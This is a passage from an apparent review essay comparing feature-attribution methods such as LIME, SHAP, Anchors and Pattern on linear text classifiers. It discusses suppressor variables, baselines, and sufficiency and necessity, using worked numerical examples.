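The contrast is puzzling, because the log-odds of a logistic regression is as linear as the output of a linear regression. The type of data is one possible cause. LIME scored between 0.70 and 0.92 on the six classification datasets without categorical features, such as a person's occupation, and below 0.5 on the other 14. Rahnama and colleagues turned each category into an on/off column, and a column that is off contributes exactly zero. SHAP and the version of LIME for tables can still give that column a nonzero score, because they compare it with typical values in the data. Part of the low agreement may therefore come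 from the choice of standard used to score the explanations.

That cannot explain the result for Spambase, which describes emails mainly by how often certain words appear and is the dataset closest to text classification. LIME scored 0.86 there and SHAP 0.22, the reverse of their order in the clinical test. Rahnama and colleagues had shifted all numerical features to an average of zero, so SHAP's formula, λ_j × (φ_j − E[φ_j]), equals the contribution, λ_j × φ_j, and SHAP should have scored close to 1.

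A third method in the study, local permutation importance, supports the same conclusion. It replaces a feature's value with values from other examples and averages the change in the output. For a linear score, the average change is λ_j × (E[φ_j] − φ_j), which is the SHAP value with the opposite sign. Since the study ignored signs, the two methods should have scored the same, but local permutation importance scored 0.55. The difference probably comes from sampling, settings or code rather than from the formulas.

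Scores also changed between the two versions of the study. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, LIME's score for logistic regression was 0.78 in the 2021 version and −0.02 in the 2023 version. A drop this large makes it risky to treat any single score from these tests as a fixed property of LIME.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods, including LIME and SHAP, on 2,000 artificial models. Each model was a sum of parts, and some parts combined several features, as in log(x₁ × x₄). LIME and SHAP give each feature its own score, so for each combined part the researchers added up its features' scores and compared the total with that part. Errors grew with the number of features, the number of combinations and the size of each combination. SHAP did best overall.

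They also trained additive models on four real datasets and measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. SHAP's error never exceeded 0.003 on tabular data and was 0.049 on images of digits, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. The finding about combined features has little relevance to a logistic regression over word counts, because each word adds to the score separately. For such models, the results suggest that users can recover each word's contribution almost exactly by adding the baseline back to SHAP's scores.

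More recent tests isolate one kind of behaviour at a time. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks and set the weights by hand, so the rule each network follows is known. One of these networks only computes a weighted sum. They found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method, the kind of fault that white-box testing is well suited to finding. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes one linear case and two non-linear ones. It compares rankings and also measures how much of an explanation's total score goes to features that are pure noise.

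### Scoring Anchors by contribution

Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that an anchor need not contain the words that contribute most. It only has to keep the prediction the same, and the ℓ-index doesn't measure whether it does. In the tree with "good", "not" and "bad", "good" fully meets the definition of an anchor.

The index measures whether a user can read an anchor as a list of top contributors, and on long reviews the user usually cannot. This warning is useful because LIME and Anchors both highlight words, and people may assume that the highlights mean the same thing. But a low score is not evidence that an anchor has low precision. A fairer test of Anchors on linear models would use the method's own target, the weight per occurrence. Rahnama and colleagues advise against using their contribution-based test for explanations that do not add up to the prediction, and leave extending it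 to Anchors for future work.

LIME does worse than rule-based explanations on a test of sufficiency that *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports for three lending datasets. An explanation of a positive prediction is sufficient if the model also makes a positive prediction in every other case that fits the reasons given. The test uses the explanations as classifiers and counts false positives. Explanations taken from the model's own rules produced none, while LIME's had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%. Like the ℓ-index, this test compares explanations with a model that anyone can read, but it favours rules, whereas the ℓ-index favours LIME.

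### Which quantity is the truth

White-box tests need a list of correct scores, and researchers have used different lists. For the patient's message, there are at least three candidates:

| Candidate | pain | chest | refill | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per occurrence, λ_j × v_j | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.5 | chest |
| Contribution, λ_j × φ_j | +2.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 | pain |
| Centred contribution, λ_j × (φ_j − E[φ_j]) | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.3 | chest |

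Anchors ranks words by weight per occurrence, LIME returns the contributions, and SHAP returns the centred contributions, so the choice of standard largely determines which method is judged correct.

Few of these researchers defend coefficients alone. Rahnama and colleagues criticise OpenXAI, a benchmark that uses a logistic regression's coefficients as the truth, because coefficients are a global explanation. In their example, two on/off features both have a coefficient of 0.422, but only the first is on, so it contributes 0.422 and the second contributes nothing.

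SHAP would explain the same case differently. If each feature is present half the time, it assigns +0.211 to the first and −0.211 to the second. The second feature, which is absent here, then counts against the prediction as much as the first counts for it.

Carmichael and Scheirer also reject raw coefficients as a standard for LIME and SHAP. SHAP's scores are already products of coefficients and values, and LIME's coefficients for tabular data refer to rescaled values, so the researchers convert both outputs into contributions before comparing them. For SHAP, they add back each feature's average contribution. In the patient's message, this changes "pain" from 0.8 to 2.4 and "chest" from 1.8 to 2.0, which removes the disagreement with LIME. The conversion shows that SHAP's arithmetic is sound, but people who use SHAP normally see the unconverted scores, which rank "chest" first.

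Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on where a feature's scale starts. Suppose a hospital model has a weight of 0.5 for each degree Celsius of body temperature. At 39°C, temperature contributes 19.5 to the score. If someone rewrites the model in Fahrenheit, with a weight of 0.278 per degree and a new intercept, the contribution becomes 28.4, even though every prediction stays the same. The centred contribution, measured from an average of 37°C, is 1.0 in both versions.

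The argument that a model uses only one decomposition therefore holds only for one way of writing the model. This may partly explain why preprocessing changed which method scored higher in the 2021 study by Rahnama and colleagues. For logistic regressions, LIME scored 0.50 and SHAP 0.40 with standardised features. With a different scaling method, LIME scored 0.32 and SHAP 0.62, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

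Zero is less arbitrary for word counts than for temperatures, because it means that the word is absent. This is a good reason to prefer contributions for text, but comparing a document with an empty one is still a choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the baseline among the details researchers must usually report to make an attribution mathematically specific. They also list the unit being scored, which for text could be a word or each of its occurrences.

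The output scale also matters, because the effects of deleting words add up exactly in log-odds but not in probability. Deleting "pain" from the patient's message lowers the probability by 0.33 and deleting "chest" lowers it by 0.24, but deleting both lowers it by 0.77. The extra 0.20 comes from deleting the two words together, and the weights don't determine how to divide it between them. Rahnama and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining log-odds, but LIME usually explains the probability.

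Naylor and colleagues met a related problem when they scored the logistic regression's own contributions on infidelity. This measure adds random noise to the TF-IDF values and checks how well an explanation predicts the change in the output, with lower scores being better. SHAP scored 0.00184, the model's own contributions 0.00192 and LIME 0.00195. They found it counterintuitive that the true explanation did not score best. But if noise changes a TF-IDF value by a small amount δ, a linear score changes by λ_j × δ, where λ_j is the feature's coefficient. This kind of test therefore favours explanations made of coefficients, and the "true" explanation consisted of contributions.

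Knowing a model completely doesn't always give us correct scores. Lee and colleagues include networks that follow any rule a user writes with "and", "or" and "not". They provide correct scores for the special cases of a plain "and" or "or", but list the ground truth as unavailable for such rules in general. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) adds that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its parts are correlated.

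All three candidates for the patient's message agree about words with a coefficient of zero, such as "Monday", so a method that ranks "Monday" highly has misdescribed the model by any of the three standards. For a word that the model does use, the candidates can disagree even about the direction of its effect. In a message that mentions "pain" once, the word contributes +0.8, but its centred contribution is −0.8 because the clinic's average is two mentions. A word can also have a non-zero coefficient without itself being a sign of urgency, since a suppressor variable can have a large coefficient merely because it cancels noise in another word.

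## The view that weights cannot be read without the data behind them

A coefficient shows how a classifier's score responds to a word. People who read an explanation often also want to know whether the word is related to the target the classifier predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even a linear model's weights can't establish this, because a suppressor variable can have a large weight without being related to the target. If they are right, when a white-box test compares LIME or SHAP with the model's own weights, both may be misleading about which words are related to the target.

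### How an unrelated feature earns a weight

Their simplest case, Example B, has two features. The target Y and the feature X₂ are independent, and the other feature is

X₁ = Y − X₂.

Someone who knows only X₁ can estimate Y, but imperfectly, because X₂ also moves X₁ up and down. Someone who knows only X₂ learns nothing about Y. Adding the two features removes the disturbance:

1 × X₁ + 1 × X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y.

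The linear model with weights of 1 and 1 therefore makes no errors. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, X₁ is −4 and the model returns 1. If X₂ is 50, X₁ is −49 and the model still returns 1. X₂ carries no information about Y, and the model's output doesn't vary with it in the data, although the equal weights suggest that the two features are equally informative. Haufe and colleagues say such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

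In Example A, the noise cannot be removed completely. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is Y plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second is only noise, with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The best linear classifier then has the weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁ / s₂, with α = 1 / √(1 + (c s₁ / s₂)²).

The factor α only rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The rest of the formula cancels noise in X₁. The best guess at that noise given X₂ is (c s₁ / s₂) × X₂, and the classifier subtracts it. For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature, X₂, has the slightly larger weight in magnitude. This weight is useful because subtracting the guess raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 97%. If c is zero, X₂ can't predict the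 noise in X₁, so its weight is zero.

Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by giving age a weight to correct for this rise.

Words can act as suppressors too. Suppose another clinic receives half its messages by email and half through a web form whose header always prints "Pain questionnaire". Urgent cases are equally common in both groups. Patients with an urgent problem write "pain" once in their own text, and the others never do. This gives four equally common kinds of message:

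| Message | "pain" | "questionnaire" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent, by email | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| urgent, by form | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| not urgent, by email | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not urgent, by form | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A single "pain" in a message is ambiguous because it may come from the patient or from the header. A linear classifier can distinguish the two cases with weights of +2 for "pain" and −2 for "questionnaire" and an intercept of −1, which produce the scores in the last column. The two weights are equal in size, although "questionnaire" appears in half of the urgent messages and half of the non-urgent ones.

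The classifier gives the form message "Pain questionnaire. Please renew my prescription." a score of −1, so it marks the message as not urgent. LIME returns +2 for "pain" and −2 for "questionnaire". SHAP's formula for independent words returns 0 for "pain", because the message contains that word exactly as often as the average message does, and −1 for "questionnaire". Anchors returns "questionnaire", since keeping that word guarantees the decision, while keeping "pain" preserves it only half the time. SHAP and Anchors agree on a word that is unrelated to urgency, so agreement between methods does not prove that a word matters outside the model.

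Suppressors don't explain the earlier disagreement over "pain" and "chest", however. Those calculations treated the words as independent, and the methods still ranked them differently.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the complaint into a formal requirement. A feature attribution method has the statistical association property if every feature it gives a non-zero score is, taken by itself, statistically associated with the target. A method can have this property and still leave out features that are associated with the target, and it can rank the features it includes in any order.

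Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular explainable AI (XAI) methods return for Example A. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input, and permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss in performance. Counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that reverses a decision, also change the suppressor.

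A few methods, including Pattern and the M-plot, give X₂ exactly zero importance. Pattern measures how each feature varies with the model's output. The M-plot shows the model's average output among examples that share a value of the feature, and in Example A that average is the same for every value of X₂. Both use the correlations in the training data, whereas LIME and the simplest version of SHAP treat the features as unrelated.

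Deletion tests of faithfulness don't detect the problem. In Examples A and B, removing X₂ makes the classifier less accurate, so a method that highlights X₂ looks faithful.

Haufe and colleagues think explanations need the property for most of their intended purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and then decides whether to trust the model. If the explanation highlights a suppressor, a symptom unrelated to flu, the doctor may reject a good model or wrongly conclude that the symptom is related to flu. Similarly, the weight on applicants' sex in a hiring model doesn't by itself show whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature.

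People do read explanations as statements about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested trained logistic regressions on artificial images. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the signal strength. An image's class affected only pixels in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so a model could use the upper-right pixels to help remove the distractor from the upper left.

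The score measured how well a method ranked class-related pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. At the strongest signal the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME's median score was only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, Anchors did poorly, and Pattern came close to 1. LIME, SHAP and Anchors all gave substantial importance to the upper right. SHAP did so even though the researchers had chosen its option that accounts for correlations.

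These low scores don't show that LIME misdescribed the classifiers. The logistic regressions' own weights also highlighted the upper right, so a method that reproduced them perfectly would score worse here than in a white-box test. The two methods that scored best on single images, both relatives of Pattern for neural networks, produced nearly the same picture for one image as for the whole dataset. They seem to describe what separates the classes in general more than what happened in a particular prediction.

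Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built the text datasets in *GECOBench* so that only gendered words indicate the label. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, for example by changing "she" to "he" or "they". A classifier has to tell the versions apart. The words they left unchanged appear equally often in all three versions, so those words have no association with the label. They changed all gendered words in one dataset, and only those that refer to the sentence's subject in a harder one.

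They trained several versions of BERT, a neural language model, and measured mass accuracy, the share of an explanation's total score that falls on the altered words. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder dataset but often exceeded it on the other dataset, where more words count as correct. LIME was among the best three methods. None of the methods applied to BERT matched a simple baseline, the covariance between each word's TF-IDF value and the label.

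That comparison needs care because the baseline never looks at the model, so it would give the same answer for a classifier that had learned nothing. The benchmark also doesn't separate faulty explanations from faulty models. BERT learned associations between gender and other words before it saw these sentences, and if it still relies on them, a faithful explanation should highlight them. Explanations were much better for a small network trained only on the balanced sentences, where one method nearly equalled the baseline. Wilming and colleagues therefore attribute part of the error to bias left over from BERT's earlier training. The results are informative about bias in BERT, but they are weak evidence about how accurately LIME or SHAP describes a logistic regression.

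### Pattern and its successors

Pattern leaves the classifier alone and replaces the weights as the explanation. For each feature x_j and model output ŷ, it calculates

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŷ) / Var(ŷ),

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance across the data. In Example B, the output equals Y. The covariance of X₁ = Y − X₂ with Y is Var(Y), which gives X₁ a value of 1, and the covariance of X₂ with Y is zero. At the clinic with the form, "pain" receives 0.5 and "questionnaire" receives 0. A rise of one point in the score goes with half an extra "pain" on average, and with no change in "questionnaire".

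Pattern has two drawbacks as an explanation of a single decision. Its values are the same for every message, and it can give nonzero values to words that the classifier ignores. If patients who write "pain" also tend to write "ache", "ache" will vary with the score and receive a positive value, even if its coefficient is zero.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that add up a curve for each feature instead of a straight line. Its method, PatternGAM, outperformed popular attribution methods in a benchmark of artificial images. The paper also applies the method to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, by a separate group (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025), also urges restraint in calling such models interpretable,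 because the data may not determine a unique set of components.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for correcting local explanations. PatternLocal first runs LIME or a similar method to get a linear approximation of the model near the input. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output. It uses this output instead of the true labels because using the labels would produce an explanation of the task rather than the model.

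In a demonstration with three features, the third helped only by cancelling noise in the other two. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave it substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. On larger artificial images, PatternLocal usually beat the other explanation methods. But when shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better, even though they do not use the classifier.

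PatternLocal needs representative training data and features that mean the same thing in every example. A bag of words has consistent features, since each one always stands for the same word. Representative data is harder to get for text, because a rare word may occur in very few messages that resemble the one under review.

Judging features one at a time also misses those that are informative only in combination, as Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley*. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two words is present, and each word appears independently in half the documents. Neither word alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. The statistical association property would forbid a score for either word. A logistic regression on word counts can't learn this rule, so the objection matters mainly for more complex models.

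### True to the model or true to the data

Deleting "questionnaire" from the prescription request raises its score from −1 to +1, so the classifier labels it urgent. The word's weight of −2 predicts this change exactly, and an explanation that gave the word zero would omit it. In this sense, the weight is correct regardless of what the word means to patients.

Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ in Example B would not affect the model's output. They mean changes in the world, which would change X₁ as well. If the patient had emailed the same request, both header words would have disappeared and the score would have stayed at −1. Editing only one input is a different experiment and has a different result.

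Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this distinction to defend the model-based answer. They separate the real features of an object from the numbers entered into an algorithm. They argue that the entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so an explanation of the algorithm should show what happens when one number changes and the others do not.

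SHAP can take either side, depending on what it assumes about words whose counts it has not yet revealed. Its interventional version is also called marginal, and its observational version conditional. They calculate the expected score differently:

- **Marginal:** keep the known counts and draw the other words' counts from all messages.
- **Conditional:** draw the other counts only from messages that share the known counts.

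For the prescription request, which contains each header word once, the expected scores are:

| Known counts | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "pain" | 0 | 0 |
| "questionnaire" | −1 | 0 |
| both | −1 | −1 |

Marginal SHAP gives "pain" 0 and "questionnaire" −1, while conditional SHAP gives each word −0.5, with both methods averaging over the two orders in which the counts can be revealed. With conditional SHAP, "questionnaire" has no effect when its count is revealed first, because form messages are as likely to be urgent as others. When its count is revealed second, it shows that the single "pain" came from the header, and the expected score falls by 1.

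Conditional SHAP therefore still credits the suppressor and lacks the statistical association property. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features always share the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first feature. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, while marginal SHAP gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.

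Marginal SHAP has a different drawback, because it evaluates the model on inputs that could never occur, such as a message with "questionnaire" but no "pain". This is harmless for a linear score, which follows the same formula everywhere, but riskier for a complex model that has learned nothing about such inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares the two versions on two tasks. The first uses a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values than when they used the other version. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature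 is set to its average.

The second task is to find genes that affect a drug response. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they shared credit within these groups. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers trained a model that spread weight across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For discovery, then, it may be easier to change the model than the explanation.

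*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

### Which purposes need which

Someone who wants to know what edit would change a classifier's decision needs an explanation that is true to the model. Contributions and marginal SHAP values provide this for a linear score, but Pattern does not. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that a developer may want just a list of the features a model uses, to remove the others.

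Their claim that quality control requires the statistical association property is too strong. Suppose the clinic changes its form's header to "Symptom questionnaire". An urgent form message now contains "pain" once, from the patient, and "questionnaire" once, so its score falls from +1 to −1. The classifier would miss every urgent message sent through the form. The weight of −2 for "questionnaire" would warn a reviewer of this, but Pattern's value of zero would not. The reviewer would still need to know about the header to see why the weight is there and when it will cause errors.

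Checks for discrimination need both the model's weights and the data. The weights show whether changing a protected attribute would change the decision, and the data show whether the attribute predicts the target or corrects another feature. Conditional SHAP can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on an attribute its developers left out. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conditional SHAP gave importance to body mass index in a linear model of mortality that did not include it, because it correlated with features such as waist circumference.

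Conclusions about which words signal urgency among patients have to start from the data, and avoiding suppressors is not enough to justify them. Ragodos and colleagues simulated linear data and found that SHAP and LIME often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, even when the features were independent. One reason is that SHAP gives a feature with a positive effect a negative score when its value is below average. They recommend using such explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

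Advice about what to change in the world also requires causal knowledge. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Carbohydrates raise the reading, so for a given reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Conditional Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from observations alone.

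## The view that the methods answer different questions

Someone who asks why a classifier made a decision may want to know how much each word contributed, which words were enough to produce the decision, or what would have changed it. These questions can have different correct answers even when everyone agrees on the model's weights. On the pluralist view, explanation methods often disagree because they address different questions, so their disagreement need not mean that any of them is wrong.

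The invented restaurant review, "Good food, good wine, good price, superb view, slow service", shows how this can happen. Its score of 1.6 is the sum of +2.25 from three uses of "good", +2.10 from "superb", −2.00 from "slow" and an intercept of −0.75.

| Question | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which word added most to the score? | "good" | Its three occurrences add 2.25, and "superb" adds 2.10. |
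| Which words were enough for a positive decision? | "superb" and one "good" | With these two in place, the score cannot fall below 0.10, whatever else disappears. |
| Which single deletion would have reversed the decision? | "superb" | Without it the score is −0.5. Deleting one "good" leaves 0.85. |

LIME, applied to the score, would rank "good" first. Anchors would return "superb" and one occurrence of "good", because "superb" alone has a precision of 0.94, just below the default threshold. SHAP with an average baseline measures something else, how each word moved the score away from that of a typical review.

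### Sufficiency and necessity

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result always occurs when the condition holds. It is necessary if the result never occurs without it. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn both ideas into probabilities. Let z be an altered version of the document, f(z) the classifier's decision about it, and c a condition such as "the review still contains 'superb'", with c(z) = 1 when the condition holds. For a decision y, the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are

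PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1) and PN(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y).

PS is the share of versions meeting the condition that also receive the decision, and PN is the share of versions receiving the decision that also meet the condition. Both depend on how the altered versions are produced, which Watson and colleagues call the context.

Suppose we keep or delete each of the words "good", "superb" and "slow" with equal probability, keeping or deleting all occurrences of a word together. Four of the eight possible versions of the review are positive: "good" alone, "superb" alone, both together, and the full review.

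| Condition | PS for "positive" | PN for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" kept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "superb" kept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "slow" kept | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "good" and "superb" both kept | 1 | 0.5 |
| at least one of them kept | 0.67 | 1 |

Keeping both words guarantees a positive decision, but half of the positive versions contain only one of them. A positive decision requires at least one, but "slow" can outweigh either word on its own.

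Watson and colleagues prove that several familiar explanations are versions of the probability of sufficiency (PS). An anchor's precision is the PS of keeping its words under the random deletions that Anchors uses. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change whose PS for the opposite decision reaches a chosen threshold.

Shapley values are less direct. When the output is a yes-or-no decision, F(S) in the Shapley formula is the probability that keeping the words in S is sufficient. A word's Shapley value is then the average amount by which adding the word raises that probability. With deletion as the baseline, the review's three words can be added in six orders. Adding "good" turns the decision positive in four of them, so its value is 2/3, and the same is true of "superb". Adding "slow" turns a positive decision negative in two orders, so its value is −1/3.

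In ordinary speech, "superb" was necessary if the review would have been negative without it. Watson and colleagues treat this kind of claim as saying that the word's absence is sufficient for the opposite decision. The claim is true of the review, but the PN of "superb" is only 0.75 because "good" alone also produces a positive decision. Two people can therefore agree on every output of the classifier and still disagree about whether a word was necessary.

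The context can matter as much. Watson and colleagues trained a neural network on film reviews and explained its negative classification of the fragment "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". Anchors returned six of the seven words, with a precision of 0.95. Their own algorithm, LENS, which lists all the minimal sufficient conditions, found that either "choose" or "even" was enough by itself. These results are compatible because LENS started from a text of placeholders and put original words back, whereas Anchors replaced words at random and left others in place. In the restaurant review, likewise, "good" is enough for a positive decision if every other word is removed, but not if "slow" may still be there.

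*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both ideas for numerical outputs. Let f_S be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest come from a reference distribution. Let R be the features outside S, and f_∅ the average output when all features come from the reference. For a tolerance ε, the set S is

- **ε-sufficient** if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε, so that keeping S nearly preserves the output.
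- **ε-necessary** if |f_R(x) − f_∅(x)| ≤ ε, so that without S the output is close to its baseline.

The paper combines the two distances into one, α × (first distance) + (1 − α) × (second distance), and looks for a small set that minimises the total. Increasing α from 0 to 1 shifts the priority from necessity to sufficiency. On brain scans, sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding, since these were enough to produce the classifier's prediction. Necessary sets covered at least part of every area, because the classifier could still detect bleeding from any that remained.

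For a linear score with independent features, however, the two distances are always equal. Both are the absolute value of the sum of the contributions outside S, measured from the reference, so changing α cannot change the best set. The best set did change with α in the paper's own test on a linear regression with ten features, but that test used correlated features and filled in missing values based on the ones it kept. Sufficiency and necessity differed there because of the correlations, not because of the linear model.

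Applying these definitions to the restaurant review, with an empty text as the reference, gives a second surprising result. Keeping only "good" leaves out +2.10 and −2.00, which nearly cancel, so "good" is sufficient and necessary for the score to within 0.10. Adding "superb" raises the error to 2.00. For the decision, however, adding "superb" helps, because "good" does not guarantee a positive result without it. The paper's stricter notion, super-sufficiency, requires every larger set to be sufficient too, which would rule out "good" at any tolerance below 2.00.

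Explaining a score and explaining a decision are therefore different tasks, even for a linear model. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A model returns 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and all three features equal 1. Changing x₁ alone reverses the decision, but changing x₂ or x₃ alone does not. Yet x₁ is not sufficient for the decision, because it contributes only 0.4 of the required 0.5.

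Mothilal and colleagues also tested the top features from LIME and SHAP on income and credit data. On two of the three datasets, they found more ways to reverse a decision by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. They conclude that the top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. This is a reason for care in using the rankings, but it does not show that LIME or SHAP miscalculated them, because a feature can account for a large share of a score without controlling the decision.

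### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account of why methods differ. They show that eight methods all fit a simple model g to the classifier f around an input x₀, by minimising the average of

ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ),

where ξ is random noise that alters the input and ℓ is a loss, a measure of how far g is from f. The methods differ only in the altered inputs they consider, called the neighbourhood, and in the loss.

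| Methods | How the input changes | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | features disappear | the classifier's output |
| C-LIME | every feature receives random noise | the classifier's output |
| SmoothGrad, plain gradients | every feature receives random noise, vanishingly small for plain gradients | the classifier's slope |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | the whole input shrinks towards zero | the classifier's slope |

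Occlusion removes one feature at a time, while LIME and Kernel SHAP remove many together and give different weights to the combinations.

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Even if an explanation is accurate to within ε throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G), the distance between the classifier f and the closest model of the simple type G. So when the classifier is more complex than the explanation, no explanation can be accurate everywhere, and asking for the best one makes sense only for a specified neighbourhood.

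Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw on the philosophy of science to reach a similar position. They compare local approximations with scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An approximation is useful to people who know where it holds but can mislead others.

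The theorem does not apply to a linear classifier's score, as Han and colleagues point out, because one linear function fits the score in every neighbourhood and d(f, G) is therefore zero. It does apply to the classifier's probabilities, which are not linear in the words.

Han and colleagues also base their rule for choosing a method on this special case. If the classifier is of the simple type, a good method should recover it exactly. For continuous features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass because they return the coefficients. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, so they fail. Han and colleagues confirmed this pattern on linear models of life expectancy and loan repayment. They recommend methods that add noise for continuous features and methods that delete features for yes-or-no features. For other discrete data, which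 would include word counts, they find none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one.

The rule is a useful check, but it cannot determine which explanation of a text classifier is right. LIME would fail it on TF-IDF values because LIME returns contributions, which Rahnama and colleagues treat as the truth. If the same review is represented by which words are present, LIME passes, because the contributions then equal the coefficients. Han and colleagues trace the failure to a detail of the loss, which gives the fitted model the list of deletions instead of the altered input. Coefficients and contributions both describe the model correctly, but the rule favours coefficients.

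Tests of explanations also depend on the choice of neighbourhood. Han and colleagues explained a neural network with several methods and then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, expecting the network's output to change little if the method was good. Each group of methods did best in the kind of neighbourhood it was built for. For LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this was when the researchers set features to zero, and for the gradient methods, it was when the researchers added noise.

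Differences in neighbourhood and loss still do not explain every disagreement on simple models. Han and colleagues' version of Kernel SHAP removes a feature by setting it to zero, so it leaves out the average baseline that separated SHAP from LIME on the patient's message. A full account also has to include the choice of baseline.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey make the baseline one of five choices that together define an attribution:

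| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent |
| Reference, or baseline | what the explanation compares the input with |
| Path | the route from the reference to the input along which a method adds up changes |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | what quantity a method passes back through a network's layers |

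Most of these choices do not affect explanations of a linear text classifier's score. The score's slope is the same everywhere, so every path from a given reference leads to the same attribution, and the weights LIME gives its perturbed copies of the text make no difference. The choice of reference still matters, as does the choice between marginal and conditional value functions if words are correlated. Because so few choices matter, simple models are a good place to trace a disagreement to its cause.

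Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers (properties that a method must satisfy, such as scores that add up to the prediction). They conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices, and otherwise reflects the differences in those choices.

Scores that answer different questions can still be informative when compared. Suppose SHAP scores a word once against an empty document and once against an average one. On a linear model with independent words, the two scores differ by λ_j × E[φ_j], the amount the word adds to the model's output on an average document. Someone who knows that only the baseline changed can use this difference to learn which words the model routinely relies on.

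For disagreements whose cause is unknown, they propose four steps:

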